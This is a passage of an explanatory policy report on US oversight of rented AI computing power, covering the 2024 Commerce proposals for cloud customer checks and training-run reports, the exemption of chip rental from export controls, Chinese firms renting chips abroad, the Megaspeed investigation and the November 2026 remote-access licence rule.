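The second example fits the partnerships in which cloud companies invest in the developers that rent from them. Without the example, a provider could have argued that giving a developer credits was an investment rather than a sale of computing services.

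### What the provider "knows"

The duty to report depends on the provider's "knowledge", a term Commerce took from its export rules. A provider has knowledge of something if it is sure of it or aware that it is highly probable. Officials could infer that awareness if the provider consciously disregarded what it knew or deliberately avoided finding out.

Lindholt's contract is a difficult case. If the threshold were 10<sup>26</sup> operations, its chips would cross it only by running well above 40 per cent of their peak speed, which is the realistic rate. The phrase "could result" suggests that the provider should report the contract anyway, but the definition of knowledge suggests that a remote possibility is not enough. A cautious provider would probably report it or ask Lindholt what it planned to train.

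Providers would have to state on the proposal's certification form what tools they use to detect reportable training runs, so a provider that had none would have to admit it to the agency enforcing the rule. This puts pressure on providers to monitor customers' chips, though the proposal does not explicitly require them to or specify how much monitoring would be enough.

### Deadlines, contents and penalties

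The provider would have to report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. If Lindholt signed on 1 March, the report would be due by 16 March. If it signed with the Stockholm reseller instead, the reseller would report to the American provider by 16 March, and the provider would pass the report to Commerce by 31 March. Providers would also have 15 days to answer follow-up questions and to correct mistakes they discovered.

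Under this timetable, Commerce would usually learn about a training run before it finished, and often before it began. But the provider would not have to wait for Commerce to reply, so Lindholt could start training on the day it signed.

The first part of the report would identify the customer and its owners in much the same way as the identity check. The second part would describe the training run:

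- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and finish dates
- training practices, including the main type of AI chip
- how the model's weights would be stored and protected
- any security incident in the past four years in which someone gained unauthorised access to model weights or source code, or caused other serious damage

The provider can estimate the first item and already knows which chips it has rented out. It generally can't know about an old security breach at Lindholt, so it would have to ask. It would then have to certify that the whole report was "true, correct, and complete", even though some of it relied on the customer's word. Commerce described a much shorter report in the introduction to the proposal, containing just the customer's details and the existence of the training run, which would have suited providers better.

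Commerce could fine a company that broke the rules up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, Lindholt's contract would be worth about $86 million, so failing to report it could cost the provider up to $173 million. Someone who broke the rules wilfully could face a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

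### Special measures against customers and countries

The special measures would let the commerce secretary order American providers to refuse accounts or attach conditions to them. One measure would apply to a country where a significant number of people used American IaaS for cyberattacks or supplied it to attackers. The other would apply to a foreign person with a pattern of doing either.

Training a powerful model is not grounds for either measure, so Commerce could not use either against Lindholt just because its model seemed dangerous. Commerce could still examine a provider and recommend steps to reduce the risk of foreigners training such models on the provider's machines. It would treat the provider's failure to take those steps as a sign of risk. It could also review the transaction under separate rules on the technology supply chain.

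If Lindholt finishes training early and rents out its spare chips, it becomes a foreign reseller and needs its own identification program. If some of its customers repeatedly use the chips to attack American companies and Lindholt does nothing, the secretary could find that it has a pattern of offering American IaaS for cyberattacks.

Before choosing a measure, the secretary would consult other departments and consider how much of Lindholt's business was legitimate and whether a milder response would be enough. For a measure against all of Denmark, the secretary would also consider how much malicious activity came from there and how well Danish authorities cooperated with American investigators. In both cases, the secretary would consider the effects on American providers and on lawful business. A measure would last up to 365 days unless the secretary extended it.

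Commerce gave two different start dates for a special measure. In the proposal's introduction, it wrote that a decision would take effect 30 days after publication, but under the rule itself no provider would have to act until 180 days after the decision. Either delay would give a hacker plenty of time to move, and hackers' ability to change servers quickly was the reason for the 2021 order. The ordinary duty to drop a negligent reseller within 30 days would often work faster. But a special measure would apply to every American provider at once, so Lindholt could not take its business to a competitor.

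### Commerce's estimate of the cost

Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms and cost them between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year.

The low and high estimates differ mainly because Commerce did not know how many American companies resold IaaS. For the low estimate, it counted 25 main providers and no resellers. For the high one, it added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although it thought most of them probably did not resell IaaS.

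Commerce then estimated how much time managers and lawyers would spend on each task. It allowed about 20 minutes to check a new account, at a cost of $39, and assumed that each firm would open 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that were subject to the rule. The largest providers presumably open far more. At that rate, a provider that checked a million foreign customers a year would spend $39 million on this task alone, though it would surely automate most of the work.

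The AI reports and the paperwork from foreign resellers would together make up only about 9 per cent of both the low and the high total. Commerce expected a provider to spend about 20 minutes on average on each training report, which seems optimistic for a document that includes a customer's history of security breaches.

The estimates cover staff time at American companies but not new software, foreign resellers' costs or the loss of customers who might move to a foreign cloud. Commerce also put no dollar value on the attacks the rule might prevent. The figures are therefore of little help in deciding whether the proposal was worth its cost.

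### The September 2024 proposal for developers and cluster owners

The 2023 order also required Commerce to collect information directly from American AI companies. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a way to do this in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposal would have covered both AI developers and companies that provide computing power, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024).

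Unlike the January proposal, this one had numerical thresholds. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, they were more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations for training a model and, for a cluster of chips, at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second with connections of 300 gigabits a second or faster. Companies would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, and BIS would send them further questions. The legal basis was mainly the Defense Production Act, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

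| | January 2024 proposal | September 2024 proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | US cloud providers | US developers and owners of large clusters |
| Whose activity | Foreign customers' | Their own |
| Model threshold | For Commerce to set later | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Cluster threshold | None | At least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second |
| Timing | Within 15 days of a transaction | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |
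| Main legal basis | Emergency powers over foreign cyber threats | Defense Production Act |

The cluster threshold equals the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s on 16-bit numbers, or about 50,000 on 8-bit numbers. A cluster at the threshold could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under 12 days at peak speed, or in about 29 days at 40 per cent of peak. A developer with a much smaller cluster, such as Lindholt's 20,000 H100s, could still cross the model threshold by training for longer, so Commerce needed both figures.

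The September proposal filled a large gap in the January one by covering American developers and companies that train on their own chips, but it would have relied on those companies' own statements. If an American developer rented a large cluster, the developer would report its model and the cloud provider would report the cluster. Neither proposal would have routinely required the provider to confirm how much compute the developer had used. Commerce would have received that confirmation from providers for foreign customers, but not for the American companies that were training most of the leading models.

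### What survived the revocation of the 2023 order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This did not automatically withdraw either proposal. A proposed rule has no legal force, but it can remain pending for years unless the agency finalises or abandons it.

BIS's spring 2025 agenda of planned rules still listed the September proposal at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). That is weak evidence that BIS meant to issue it, because the agenda also listed the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule at that stage, although BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would replace that rule. Commerce does not appear to have finalised the September proposal since.

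Export Compliance Daily's highlights of the agenda did not include the identity rule. They did include a rule on "cloud computing products and services", which is easy to confuse with it but concerns suppliers rather than the identity of their customers. *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes that rule as dealing with the ownership and control of companies that supply cloud products.

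In spring 2026, AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the identity rule as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, although the entry summarised a copy of the rule from March 2025. Commerce appears to have neither finalised nor formally withdrawn the rule, so American providers do not have to run the identity checks or file the training reports it describes.

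The legal basis for the identity check remains in place, so Commerce is still under instruction to propose identity checks and special measures. In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), President Trump extended the 2015 emergency for another year from 1 April 2026. He listed his 2021 order among the steps taken to address the emergency and noted that the 2023 order had been revoked.

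The duties that came from the 2023 order have a weaker legal basis. The 2021 order mentions "sub-lessees" of American IaaS, which might let Commerce keep some checks on the customers of foreign resellers, but it contains no instruction to collect reports on AI training. Commerce did not include the 2023 order in the rule's list of legal authorities, but elsewhere in the proposal it attributed the training report entirely to that order. To require the report now, Commerce would need a new presidential instruction or an argument that existing statutes give it the power.

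## How renting chips fell outside export controls

Even if Commerce had finalised the 2024 proposal, an American provider that identified a customer as Chinese could have kept renting chips to it. From late 2023 a Chinese company needed a US licence to buy an NVIDIA H100, and so did its subsidiary in Singapore, because the rules also covered companies whose parent was headquartered in China. Either company could rent the same chip by the hour without a licence.

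Renting chips fell outside export controls because the controls regulate movement, and a rented chip stays where it is when a customer logs in to it. BIS's rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover goods, software and technology that leave the United States or move from one foreign country to another. *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing* (Villasenor, 2016) gives the example of controlled data found on a server in Europe. Whether anyone has broken US export law depends largely on whether the data travelled there from the United States.

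### The 2009 and 2014 opinions

In October 2008, a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to cloud computing. BIS advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). Anything the provider did send, such as controlled software for connecting to the service or an unpublished technical manual, could still be an export.

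BIS also advised that the provider was not the exporter of the results a customer computed and took away, because the customer got the main benefit. For an AI developer, those results would include the trained model. The provider also did not have to ask about the customer's nationality, though Commerce proposed requiring providers to ask fifteen years later.

BIS based its reply on the facts the company had given, and the service the company described was different from what a frontier developer buys. The company's system moved jobs around a large pool of machines, and it could not see what its customers were running, whereas a frontier developer leases thousands of specific chips for years.

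Some computers had left the United States under a licence exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, even remotely. In another of its 2009 answers, BIS confirmed that this condition still applied if the new owner used the computer to sell a cloud service. It made an exception for clouds in which nobody could tell which machine a user was on, but the operator of a dedicated cluster can tell. BIS had therefore already accepted in 2009 that it could attach conditions about remote users to hardware it allowed out of the country, an idea the government took up again in 2026.

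The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a second, narrower opinion, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), about a company that wanted to let foreign customers use software on an American server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, because the user sent in data and got processed data back, but thought there might be an export of technology. It relied on its 2009 reasoning and did not reconsider whether renting compute should count as an export.

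Lawyers nevertheless treated the question as settled. DeButts (2014) read the new opinion as the last of three opinions that together let providers serve customers abroad without an export licence. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the 2014 opinion as reaffirming the 2009 one. Wiley concludes that until November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to chips to users in places where exporting those chips would have required a licence.

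### What remained illegal

A US person needs a licence for any service that it knows will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS pointed out in 2009 that this rule covers cloud services, even though the EAR do not otherwise apply to them. But the rule applies only if the provider knows about such a use, and a provider that cannot see its customer's code will seldom know.

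Whether an American provider can rent compute to a blacklisted company depends on which list the company is on. The Treasury Department keeps a list of people and companies whose property it has blocked under US sanctions. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2012) advised that Treasury would probably object to an American provider serving anyone on it. BIS's Entity List restricts the supply of items subject to the EAR. The 2009 opinion does not mention the Entity List, but by its reasoning a company on that list could rent compute, because it would receive no item. Egan and Heim wanted to close this gap by requiring a licence for large rentals.

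Whether a rental is lawful also depends on how the chips were exported. One provision, General Prohibition 10, forbids anyone to use or service an item they know was exported illegally. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warns that almost anything a data centre does with a chip could fall under it. If an operator in Malaysia had lied to get its chips, a customer who knew this could break US law by using them.

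### Chinese companies that rented abroad

Journalists reported most of the known cases. In August 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 organisations that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Shenzhen University, for example, used a Chinese intermediary to get an AWS account with access to A100 and H100 chips, on which it spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000). At an assumed price of $5 per chip per hour, that would pay for eight chips for about a month, which is useful for research but far too little to train a large model.

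The later cases are much bigger. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data, because sending that much data over the internet would have been slow and conspicuous. The company had rented about 300 servers there. In November 2025 the Journal traced some 2,300 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to a data centre in Jakarta, where the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat was to rent them to INF Tech, a Shanghai developer. A month later the Financial Times reported that Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, was using Blackwell chips near Osaka through the Japanese company Datasection.

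| Customer | Provider and place | Chips | Legal position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shenzhen University | AWS, through a Chinese intermediary | A100s and H100s, number unknown | Rental generally lawful at the time |
| Unnamed Chinese developer | Data centre in Malaysia | About 300 servers, or 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server | Rental generally lawful at the time |
| INF Tech | Indosat, Jakarta | About 2,300 Blackwells | Rental generally lawful at the time |
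| Tencent | Datasection, near Osaka | About 15,000 Blackwells | Rental generally lawful at the time |
| Chinese customers of Megaspeed | Megaspeed, Southeast Asia | Unknown | Rental suspected; US authorities are investigating possible diversion |

"Generally lawful" applies only if the chips had reached the data centre legally and the customer was not doing prohibited weapons or military-intelligence work. Reporters could not check the customer's work any better than a provider could.

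These cases show only the minimum compute that Chinese companies accessed this way, because data centre operators keep their customer lists private. A Blackwell chip is roughly 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so the Indonesian and Japanese clusters together equal about 40,000 H100s. That is about 0.3 per cent of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and around 4 per cent of the compute that Chinese companies owned.

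The total is small, but the chips were in large, well-connected clusters, which training runs need. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the Osaka cluster alone could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about three months. Moonshot forecast that losing overseas compute would at least double the time between its major models, which suggests that the known cases are a small part of the whole.

### The suspicions about Megaspeed

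Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that runs data centres in Southeast Asia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that it had bought about $2 billion of NVIDIA products. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, this would be about 50,000 chips, more than all the other known cases combined.

US officials suspect that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). If it did no more than that before November 2026, it probably broke no export rule. Officials also suspect it of diversion, meaning that it passed on the chips themselves to unauthorised users, which would be illegal.

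The New York Times described Megaspeed as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company, 7Road. If its real headquarters were in China, a supplier would have needed a licence to ship it advanced chips anywhere in the world.

The Department of Justice (2026) gave the official account in a joint statement with Commerce on 17 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025 NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges in the statement.

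*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Commerce stopped its own inquiry after NVIDIA's lawyer intervened. The two departments issued their statement eight days later, saying they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting. The two accounts may not conflict, since Commerce may have stopped work on a case that Justice was taking over, but the statement does not mention NVIDIA's lawyer.

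Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes its claim that six months of inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and NVIDIA had found "no evidence" of illicit transfers. NVIDIA has called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked", though its statement carries less weight than it might because it had stopped selling to Megaspeed by then. Singapore is separately investigating suspected corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers.

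Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If every chip were found, the count could be good evidence against diversion, but it could not show who had been using the chips.

On 25 November 2026 BIS added seven companies, Megaspeed and related companies, to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not assert that any had taken place. Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume that it should refuse. The government did not have to prove a crime to impose this penalty, which is severe for a data centre company.

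### The argument for letting Chinese companies rent

Some people thought the government should not restrict chip rentals. They argued that a Chinese developer that rents NVIDIA chips writes its software for them, pays companies that buy American hardware, and has less reason to help Huawei or another Chinese chip designer improve its products. If relations worsen, the United States can cut off the developer's access. Egan and Heim made a version of this argument in 2023 when they opposed a complete ban. The Trump administration has also argued, as Morgan Lewis notes, that exporting the American "AI stack" serves national security as well as business.

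The ability to cut off a customer is an advantage when the provider is a US company such as AWS. But in the largest known cases, the providers were Indonesian and Japanese, and the US government had no routine way to learn who their customers were or to end a lease. It could threaten to withhold future chips, but that is a slow and clumsy way to deal with one customer.

Renting also probably did little to slow China's chip industry. Beijing was already supporting domestic chips for its own strategic reasons, and Chinese factories were struggling to make enough good ones, so rented chips mostly add to the computing power Chinese developers have. Moonshot's forecast complicates both sides' arguments. It shows that the company depends on foreign compute, as advocates of renting wanted, but also how much faster that compute lets it work.

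The argument supports rentals from providers that the US government can supervise. It gives much less support to the situation before November 2026, when Chinese companies could rent chips almost anywhere and nobody had to report it.

### Attempts to close the gap, 2024 to 2026

The most direct attempt to bring chip rental under export controls was a bill, the Remote Access Security Act. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the EAR, to let the government control remote access to an item as well as its export. The bill defines remote access broadly as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, including through a cloud service, from somewhere other than the item's location. BIS would still have to write rules on which chips, customers and uses needed a licence, because the bill would not itself forbid any rental.

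The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate does not appear to have passed that one either.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meanwhile tried to limit how many chips abroad were available to rent. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, tightened controls on chips and added a new control on the weights of certain advanced models. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), the rule created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions.

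The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners could import chips fairly freely, while China and other arms-embargoed countries faced a policy of denial. Most other countries were each capped at about 790 million TPP through 2027, or some 50,000 H100s. Data centre operators that met security and reporting conditions could apply for approval to install more. An approved American company could put no more than 7 per cent of its AI compute in any one capped country and had to keep at least half in the United States.

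A national cap limits rentals only indirectly. INF Tech's cluster would have used roughly a tenth of Indonesia's allowance, so the cap alone would not have prevented the deal. The conditions on approved operators might have done more, because they gave BIS some influence over how a data centre abroad did business. BIS never tested them, because in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, it announced that it would not enforce the rule.

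According to Morgan Lewis, the same announcement came with guidance for chip suppliers. BIS warned that Chinese companies could use advanced chips to train AI models for weapons or military intelligence, and listed warning signs that a supplier should look into before shipping. One was an IaaS provider that could not confirm that its users were headquartered outside China. BIS also asked suppliers to check data centres more carefully if they had more than 10 megawatts of power for AI servers. Ten megawatts can run about 7,000 H100s, if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling.

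Ordinary rentals, such as those serving a Chinese shopping app, remained legal under the guidance. A supplier needed a licence if it knew of a prohibited use. But export law defines knowledge broadly, so ignoring a warning sign was risky. In July 2025 BIS reached the first settlement based on what an exporter had "reason to know", for $140 million. A cautious supplier might well have started asking data centres about their tenants, even though BIS had not changed its 2009 position.

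In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), to consider licences to export certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The terms in the Federal Register limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. The recipient must also run "rigorous" KYC checks to keep unauthorised parties, such as those subject to BIS's restrictions on particular users, from accessing the chips remotely.

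These terms apply to chips shipped under such a licence. A data centre in Beijing had to screen its remote users to get a chip like the H200, while one in Malaysia could buy the faster Blackwell without agreeing to do so. BIS had shown that it could control rentals through hardware licences, but it could not do so where the hardware needed no licence.

On 26 February 2026 BIS sent a draft final rule, "AI Action Plan Implementation", to the White House for review, and on 13 March it withdrew the draft. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) found no explanation for the withdrawal. The official agenda described the project as replacing parts of the AI Diffusion Rule with a simpler framework for deploying American AI abroad. It did not mention remote access, so the draft may not have been an attempt to close the gap. Still, its withdrawal left suppliers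 with no replacement for a rule that BIS would not enforce.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access in November 2026. It explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. The rule requires a licence for the chips that go into such data centres, and narrows the 2009 position without abandoning it. In the rule, BIS also made claims about the legality of earlier deployments that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable", and if BIS acts on them, some rentals that lawyers had considered safe may be disputed.

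## The November 2026 rule on remote access

The November 2026 rule regulates shipments of advanced chips, and logging in to a chip remotely is still not an export in itself. Anyone who ships an advanced chip to a data centre abroad now needs a US licence if they know the data centre will supply a large amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A separate licence requirement covers most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are.

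In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", following Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The term is just a new name for AI, though researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people. An "advanced SI semiconductor" in the rule is an ordinary AI chip such as NVIDIA's H100.

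### Which chips the rule covers

According to Morrison Foerster, the remote-access control covers advanced AI chips (US export control code 3A090), computers containing them (4A090), some related products listed under other codes, and the associated software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory. Since late 2023, a data centre chip has generally fallen under 3A090 if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Some slower chips also fall under 3A090 if their performance is high relative to their area.

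TSMC makes many of these chips in Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States. They are still subject to US law under the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. BIS kept the worldwide version of that rule for advanced chips. Export law also exempts foreign products with only a small share of American content, but a company cannot use that exemption here if there is knowledge of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain.

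### What the supplier knows, and about whom

The licence requirement depends on the supplier's "knowledge" at the time of the shipment, a term as broad here as in the 2024 proposal. For example, a Taiwanese server maker shipping 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Osaka would need a licence if it knew that a Shanghai developer would rent them. Putting a Japanese reseller between the data centre and the developer would not remove the requirement, because the rule covers indirect as well as direct access.

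The rule covers a customer if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a country in Group D:5. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* listed 22 countries in that group, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. Hong Kong counts as part of China. Where the customer's staff log in from doesn't matter, so the rule covers a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore.

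BIS calls this "a logical extension of existing controls", and the headquarters test is not new. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* traces it to a rule that took effect in November 2023 and covered chips destined for such companies anywhere in the world. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS confirmed this in guidance on 31 May 2026.

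### How many chips make 12 million TPP

The rule applies when a data centre supplies these companies with a "significant" amount of compute, which means more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Dividing by the score of an H100 gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

With the usual eight chips to a server, it takes 95 servers to exceed the threshold. A Blackwell chip is roughly 2.3 times as fast, at about 36,300 TPP, so the threshold is about 330 chips. NVIDIA sells Blackwells in systems of 72, so four systems are below the threshold and five exceed it.

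This is very little compute by the standards of frontier training. At 40 per cent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second and would take about ten and a half years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The 330 Blackwells would take about as long, since the threshold adjusts for speed. To finish in 116 days, a developer would need about 33 times as much hardware.

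Still, the same 760 chips could perform nearly 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year, close to the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A low threshold also makes it harder to assemble a large training run from small rentals. Because the threshold is based on capacity rather than work done, it covers companies that serve finished models to users as well as those that train new ones. The length of the rental also doesn't matter. A customer could rent 750 H100s for five years without crossing the threshold, while one that rented 800 for a weekend would exceed it.

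The known cases of Chinese customers renting chips abroad illustrate what the rule does and does not cover. The table assumes that the chips in Malaysia were H100s, which reporters did not establish.

| Customer and place | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Compared with the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shenzhen University, on AWS | About 8, judging by what it spent | 0.13 million | About 1% |
| Unnamed developer, Malaysia | About 2,400 | 38 million | 3 times |
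| INF Tech, Jakarta | About 2,300 Blackwells | 83 million | 7 times |
| Tencent, near Osaka | About 15,000 Blackwells | 545 million | 45 times |

The threshold clearly separates the university from the companies. Smaller users can still rent chips, including Chinese researchers who want a few dozen for an experiment.

BIS's introduction to the rule leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to Chinese customers individually or combined, because it refers in one place to compute for "an entity" and in another to compute for "companies". The difference could matter a great deal to operators with many small Chinese customers. If ten Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, none of them comes near the threshold, but together they exceed it, so a cautious operator would count their compute together.

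### Data centres that work as one

The 12 million TPP threshold applies to a single data centre or to the combined total across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster between two buildings. If a Chinese customer rents 400 H100s in each of two linked data centres, each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP, and the total of 12.6 million exceeds the threshold.

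Large cloud companies connect their sites, so the definition could count much of a provider's network together. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the compute that serves customers from China and the other listed countries separate from the rest. It also suggests commenting to BIS on the threshold and the method of adding sites together.

The definition is less effective against a customer that rents from several unconnected providers. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten companies without any single data centre supplying enough to need a licence. Ten scattered clusters are a poor substitute for one when training a large model, but they would work well for inference or many small experiments.

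### When the customers change after the sale

A data centre may have no Chinese customers when it buys its chips and gain some later. If it then starts supplying them with more than the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the change must get a licence, even if they had no part in buying the chips.

The rule can govern rentals because US export law covers "in-country transfers", which include a change in the use or user of an item within one foreign country, even if the item doesn't move. If a Japanese data centre takes 1,000 H100s away from a local bank and leases them to a Shanghai developer, BIS now treats that as a change in use that needs permission. BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing still stand in part, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, but they may be of little help to anyone running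 a large cluster abroad.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The remote-access licence does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), the exemption applies only if the customer uses the compute exclusively for this purpose and reports are filed.

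The exemption spares an obvious group of Chinese businesses with customers abroad, but it is the hardest part of the rule to check, because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model. A data centre operator normally cannot look at a customer's code, so it can check only from outside whether the customer meets the "exclusively" condition.

### The 90-day deadline

Data centres that were already supplying significant compute to these companies before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A pending application is apparently not enough. BIS will consider applications case by case and has neither promised approval nor announced a policy of refusal.

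An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which suggests it would lose access to new chips rather than be fined for using the ones it has. BIS also made a conditional 30-day exception for certain shipments already in transit.

### Shipments to five countries

The second licence requirement depends on the destination. BIS considers that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries or transfer them within one, regardless of the 12 million TPP threshold. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

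The requirement does not apply if the company receiving or using the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the reports are filed. Sources differ on who must file them. Stan writes that the exempt companies must do so every month, while Morrison Foerster puts the duty on whoever sends the chips (the exporter, re-exporter or transferor). Both can be right, since an American cloud company often ships its own servers to its own data centre. But if it buys from a server maker in Taiwan, its exemption would, on Morrison Foerster's reading, depend on the server maker filing the reports.

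The exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage in Southeast Asia, because a Singaporean competitor that wants the same chips for the same local customers has to apply and wait. But American companies are still subject to the remote-access control, which has no exception for US ownership. The table shows how the two requirements combine.

| Situation | Five-country licence | Remote-access licence |
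| --- | --- | --- |
| A Singaporean company imports 500 H100s for local customers | Needed | Not needed |
| An American cloud company sends 2,000 H100s to its own Singapore site for local customers | Not needed, if the reports are filed | Not needed |
| The same company sends 1,000 H100s there for a Shanghai developer | Not needed, if the reports are filed | Needed |
| A Japanese company imports 1,000 H100s to Osaka for a Shanghai developer | Not needed | Needed |
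| A data centre in Virginia rents 1,000 H100s to a Shanghai developer | Not needed | Not needed |

### Data centres inside the United States

The licence is for exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, which explains the last row of the table. A supplier delivering a chip to Virginia does none of these, because in-country transfers take place within foreign countries. BIS writes in the rule's introduction that the remote-access control covers data centres "wherever located", but it also describes its purpose as controlling computing power in foreign data centres.

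A Chinese company can apparently still rent thousands of advanced chips in US data centres without a licence. The US government can supervise a data centre in Virginia much more easily than one in Johor, but it has no routine way of finding out about these rentals because Commerce never finalised the 2024 proposal.

### What data centres have to check

Data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must find out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes this as a requirement that overseas data centres serving companies from such countries identify their end users.

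The due diligence check is broader than the licence test. The licence test depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, while the check covers any ownership or control. A Singapore start-up with no parent company and a Chinese investor holding a 30 per cent stake is probably not a covered customer, but the data centre still has to find out about the investor and then decide whether the start-up is really run from Singapore. It also has to ask whether any customer is renting on behalf of someone else, and keep a running total of what covered customers use across its linked sites.

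The rule in effect imposes a know-your-customer duty on foreign operators. The US government introduced it through export law after failing to impose such a duty on American providers. A Malaysian data centre must now investigate its customers' owners to comply with an American rule, while a data centre in Virginia has no equivalent duty for the same customers.

### Foundries and the old AI Diffusion Rule

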